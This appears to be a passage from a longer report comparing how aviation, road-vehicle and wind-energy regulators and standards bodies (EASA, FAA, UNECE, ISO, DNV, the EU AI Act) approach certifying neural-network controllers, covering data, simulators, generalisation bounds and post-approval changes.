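The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its approach to learned components "learning assurance". Developers look for errors in the data and training as systematically as they would in code. *CoDANN II* (2021), from a joint project between EASA and Daedalean, a company that develops AI for aircraft, describes this work as a W-shaped cycle. Developers start from the requirements, prepare the data, train the network and check it. They then install it on the aircraft's hardware and check it again.

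Developers first define an operational design domain, the conditions in which the network has to work. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) calls this definition central to learning assurance. It finds that EASA gives developers little guidance on how to write one, and proposes a method. For a pitch controller, the domain might include turbulence of up to 18 percent. Under that definition, Coquelet and colleagues would have had to test their network above 14 percent, the level at which it fell behind. The definition should also cover combinations of conditions, not only the range of each one.

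The data must represent that domain. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA expects developers to set requirements for how complete and correct the data must be, to keep training and test data separate, and to record which data and training run produced each version of the network. If the data come from a simulation code, their correctness depends on the code, so engineers still need to compare the code with measurements.

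EASA also asks for a numerical bound on how well the network generalises, meaning how well it performs on cases it has not seen. One such bound is simple when each test case is either right or wrong. If developers draw n independent cases from the operating domain, then with confidence 1 − δ

true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

With 10,000 cases and 95 percent confidence, the last term is about 1.2 percentage points, so a network that got 0.5 percent of the cases wrong would have a true error rate of at most about 1.7 percent.

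This suits a network that classifies photographs better than one that controls a machine. Each command from a controller changes the next state it receives, so 10,000 successive commands are not 10,000 independent cases. Engineers could count each complete run as one case, but they would then have far fewer cases. EASA managed MLEAP, a two-year research project funded by the EU's Horizon Europe programme, to find concrete means of compliance with learning assurance. The project studied generalisation, data and robustness.

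The last check covers the version of the network that flies. EASA wants developers to document the conversions made to produce it and show that they do not degrade the network. For example, developers may store weights between −1 and 1 in 8 bits to save memory. The available values are then about 0.008 apart, so rounding can change a weight by up to 0.004. In a unit with 100 inputs of size 1, these errors could add up to 0.4 in the worst case, although most would normally cancel. The same check would apply to the network that Didier and colleagues moved from MATLAB to C++ and ran at a different interval.

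EASA's principles are also relevant to learned plant models. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests that an AI-based tool may need no qualification of its own if people fully and independently verify its output. A surrogate that only selects load combinations for the physical code would meet that condition only partly, because nobody would verify most of the combinations it ranked as harmless.

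### Which networks the aviation rules would admit

Most of these documents are still provisional. EASA published Issue 2 of its guidance, a concept paper, in March 2024. EASA (2026) proposed Issue 3 in June 2026, which adds reinforcement learning and operations with no person present, and took comments until 12 August. The guidance is meant to lead to regulation. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as its response to the high-risk requirements of the EU AI Act. A second proposal, due in 2026 according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* (2025), would apply these specifications to particular areas of aviation.

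SAE International, which writes engineering standards, is preparing a joint standard with EUROCAE, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. It grew out of SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), a study of gaps in existing standards. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee was working through about 1,800 comments and aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. It missed that date, and in autumn 2026 its page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed ED-324 as a draft with a target of 31 December.

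The draft limits the first issue to supervised learning, in which a network trains on examples that come with the right answers. Training must end before the network enters service, and the network may not be used above level C. Most of the learned turbine controllers described earlier would not qualify because they used reinforcement learning. EUROCAE plans a report on what reinforcement learning would require, with a target date of June 2027.

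None of this allows learning during operation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed, from "learning" systems, which keep changing, and will start with the fixed ones. Engineers can train a network by reinforcement learning and then freeze it, so the inclusion of reinforcement learning in EASA's proposed Issue 3 does not mean that EASA would accept a controller that keeps changing in flight.

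Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially accept no machine learning at level A or B, and an airliner's primary flight controls normally belong at level A. A manufacturer might argue for a lower level by adding a monitor and backup of the kind described in ASTM's F3269. It would have to justify the lower level in the safety assessment of the whole aircraft, since EASA does not lower the level just because the network is part of a larger system.

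The FAA thinks the draft joint standard concentrates too much on the development process and too little on the finished network. It wants applicants to set requirements for measurable properties, including the expected error, the statistical confidence in it, and the sensitivity of the output to small changes in the input. Sensitivity corresponds to the steepness L, which determines whether engineers can infer the network's behaviour at 15 metres per second from tests at 14 and 16. The FAA's concern is reasonable, because a team can follow every step of a process and still produce a poor network. But measurements of a finished network are only as good as the test data, and the process records show where that data came from.

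#### A network that recommends a cruising level

The clearest example of an agreed route to approval is an advisory function from Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer. A small neural network suggests an efficient cruising altitude to the pilot, replacing an algorithm that needed much more computation. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network, its operating domain, training data and test results. The FAA then agreed on a method of compliance and recorded it in an issue paper, a document that settles how one applicant can meet the rules.

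Collins and the FAA deliberately chose an easy case. The function is at level D, where DO-178C does not require structural coverage, so they avoided that problem. The conventional algorithm could presumably also supply the correct output for any number of test inputs, whereas a controller trained by reinforcement learning has no such reference.

The agreement covers how to show compliance for this function, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA to give its first formal approvals of AI applications by the end of 2025. No civil authority is known to have approved a learned controller that moves an aircraft's control surfaces.

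### Self-driving vehicles and their simulators

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each vehicle type. It covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). A parallel Global Technical Regulation is for countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

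Autonomous Vehicle International reported that UN Regulation No. 185 would enter into force about a month after adoption. Early 2027 seems more likely, because governments usually have six months to object to a new UN regulation of this kind. There are no known approvals under the regulation.

Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* quotes the draft's requirement that an automated driving system drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". The manufacturer must make a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes parallel rules under which the evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads, and the manufacturer must also run a safety management system. Auditors examine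 how the management system works throughout the vehicle's life.

Road tests alone would take too long to show that a driving system is safe enough. If human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, the 3/n rule requires 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95 percent confidence that the system is no worse than they are. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour day and night would need almost 14 years to drive that far. Simulation can cover many more situations, including dangerous ones, and track tests can repeat a few of them with a real car. Road tests are useful mainly for finding situations that nobody thought to simulate.

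#### What makes a simulator credible

Because so much depends on simulation, the rules require evidence for the simulator itself. UN News (2026) reports that virtual test tools must meet strict credibility criteria. The European Union's 2022 rules for automated vehicles include a similar assessment, in which the manufacturer documents the software versions, the origin of the data and the experience of the people who run the simulations. The manufacturer also checks the code for programming and numerical errors, compares its results with physical tests and estimates the remaining uncertainty.

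Comparing two simulators would not be enough, because both can contain the same error. Suppose both use the same tyre data and let a car brake at 8 metres per second squared, but the real car manages only 7. From 20 metres per second, the simulated car stops in 25 metres in both programs. If a pedestrian stands just over 25 metres ahead, the real car, braking from the same speed, hits the pedestrian at about 7 metres per second, or 25 kilometres per hour. A few braking tests on a track would expose the error.

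Validation also has to match the simulator's use. That error in braking might hardly matter in a simulation of gentle lane changes, so engineers have to state the simulator's purpose, choose a tolerance and show that physical tests cover the range in which they rely on it. The same applies to the driving simulator in which Prebet and colleagues found that a "brake" command could make a car speed up, a fault that a comparison with any real car would have revealed.

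Wind certification also requires measurements, but engineers take them late in the process, on the prototype of one turbine model. The UN approach assesses the simulator's credibility separately, which suits learned controllers because they may have learned to exploit the simulator's errors during training. A draft guidance document that GlobalAutoRegs summarises explains how to apply the credibility framework and adds no obligations.

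#### Two ISO documents for the safety case

ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as a camera system that works as built but fails to recognise a pedestrian in low sun. Its older companion, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a failed sensor or a software error. Most of the dangers of a learned controller are of the first kind, because the computer executes the network correctly and the resulting command is still wrong.

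ISO 21448 divides situations by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Engineers make known hazards rarer or less severe, then search for unknown ones through varied tests, until the remaining risk is acceptable. Design load cases mostly cover hazards that wind engineers already know. A network's mistake in moderate wind with an unusual wave would be an unknown hazard, so engineers following the standard would be expected to look for it.

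ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) applies the ideas of both standards to AI in road vehicles. It covers the AI's safety requirements, its data sets, the argument that it is safe enough, and monitoring after release. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish faster and with less agreement than a full standard. A manufacturer can use both documents to organise the evidence for its safety case, but neither replaces legal approval.

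After approval, the manufacturer must monitor the vehicles and report safety problems, and the vehicles must record relevant data. An earlier rule, UN Regulation No. 156, requires manufacturers to track software versions and assess whether an update affects the approval. The FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomes the new regulations in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* but calls them the beginning of an evolving framework rather than definitive validation of the technology. That description is fair, since no manufacturer is known to have completed approval under them.

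### DNV's practice for AI-enabled systems

DNV's general guidance on AI is the recommended practice DNV-RP-0671, *Assurance of AI-enabled systems* (2023); the 2023 edition remains current. It describes how to build confidence that a system meets expectations by learning more about its properties and behaviour. In a presentation on the practice, DNV's Hafver (2025) says that people should assess the system as a whole because AI systems are complex, and update the assessment often because the systems change. A companion practice refers to DNV documents on data quality and digital twins, according to GlobalSpec.

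The practice applies to AI in any industry, so it is much more general than the rules for turbines, where a type certificate depends on particular load cases, measurements and protection functions. It is not listed as a condition of type certification in DNV's public descriptions. A manufacturer could most plausibly use it to support a claim of equivalent safety, which DNV's schemes accept for unusual designs, but the manufacturer and certifier would still have to agree on numerical load limits.

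When DNV launched the practice, it warned that each new data point could invalidate a conventional certificate, which normally lasts three to five years. The warning applies to a controller that learns in operation, but not to a frozen network. New data may show that the wind at a site differs from the wind in training. That is a reason to reassess the turbine, but it would also be one if the turbine used a PI controller.

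In later work, DNV recommends continuous monitoring and regular updates to the evidence. For a turbine, that could mean comparing measured loads with predictions every month and investigating when the difference between them grows. Like the yearly reports on wind farm control, these checks would protect against fatigue better than against extreme loads.

### When the EU AI Act applies

The EU AI Act could class a learned controller as high-risk if it is a safety component in the operation of critical infrastructure, including the electricity supply, or a safety component of a product that EU safety law already covers and that needs an outside assessment. The Act's definition of a safety component includes parts whose failure would endanger people or property, so a learned pitch controller might qualify even though the turbine has a separate protection system.

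Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for both groups. For critical infrastructure, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (National Law Review, 2026). For AI in regulated products, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL (2026). The law firm CMS attributes the delay to late standards and guidance and to slow progress in setting up national authorities.

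The duties include risk management, technical documentation, automatic logging, human oversight and a conformity assessment. Some of these need interpretation for a fast controller. A turbine's controller issues a command every 0.0125 seconds, or about 6.9 million a day. Nobody can approve each one, so human oversight would have to mean that an operator can recognise a problem and stop the turbine.

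For aircraft and road vehicles, the Act works mainly through the laws of those sectors, which is why EASA is writing its own specifications. The rules for machinery, which includes wind turbines, changed during the negotiations. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* (2026) reports that a provisional agreement in May exempted AI in machinery from double regulation. The exemption probably survived, since A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes the later changes to the text as mainly technical and notes that the final regulation also amends the Machinery Regulation.

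If it did, a turbine manufacturer would meet the requirements mainly through machinery law. The Machinery Regulation is due to apply from January 2027. In its original form, it already required an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning, though it is less clear whether a frozen network counts as evolving. An operator that uses AI to run a group of wind farms might instead come under the rules for critical infrastructure, with the earlier date. These legal duties are separate from type certification, and meeting one does not satisfy the other.

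### Evidence required in each sector

The table includes binding rules, drafts and voluntary guidance. It lists EASA's guidance and the draft joint standard for aviation, and the existing certification rules and DNV's practice for wind energy.

| Evidence | Aviation | Road vehicles | Wind energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Defined operating domain, documented quality, separate training and test data | ISO/PAS 8800 covers data sets, but is voluntary | DNV guidance on data quality, voluntary |
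| Simulator | Tool qualification if people rely on its output without an independent check | Credibility assessment, including comparison with physical tests | Certifier's own load calculation, then comparison with loads on a prototype |
| Controller | Bound on generalisation, robustness tests, check of the installed network; at first only supervised learning up to level C | Safety case, with simulation, track and road tests | Design load cases and independent protection; no special rules for networks known |
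| Field evidence | Data recording and monitoring in service | Monitoring, incident reports and recorded driving data | Prototype measurements, then yearly reports of damage to important parts |
| Changes after approval | New assessment of whatever the change affects; no learning in operation | Audited safety management and control of software updates | Numbered versions; renewed certification if a change affects loads, with a shorter procedure for controller updates |
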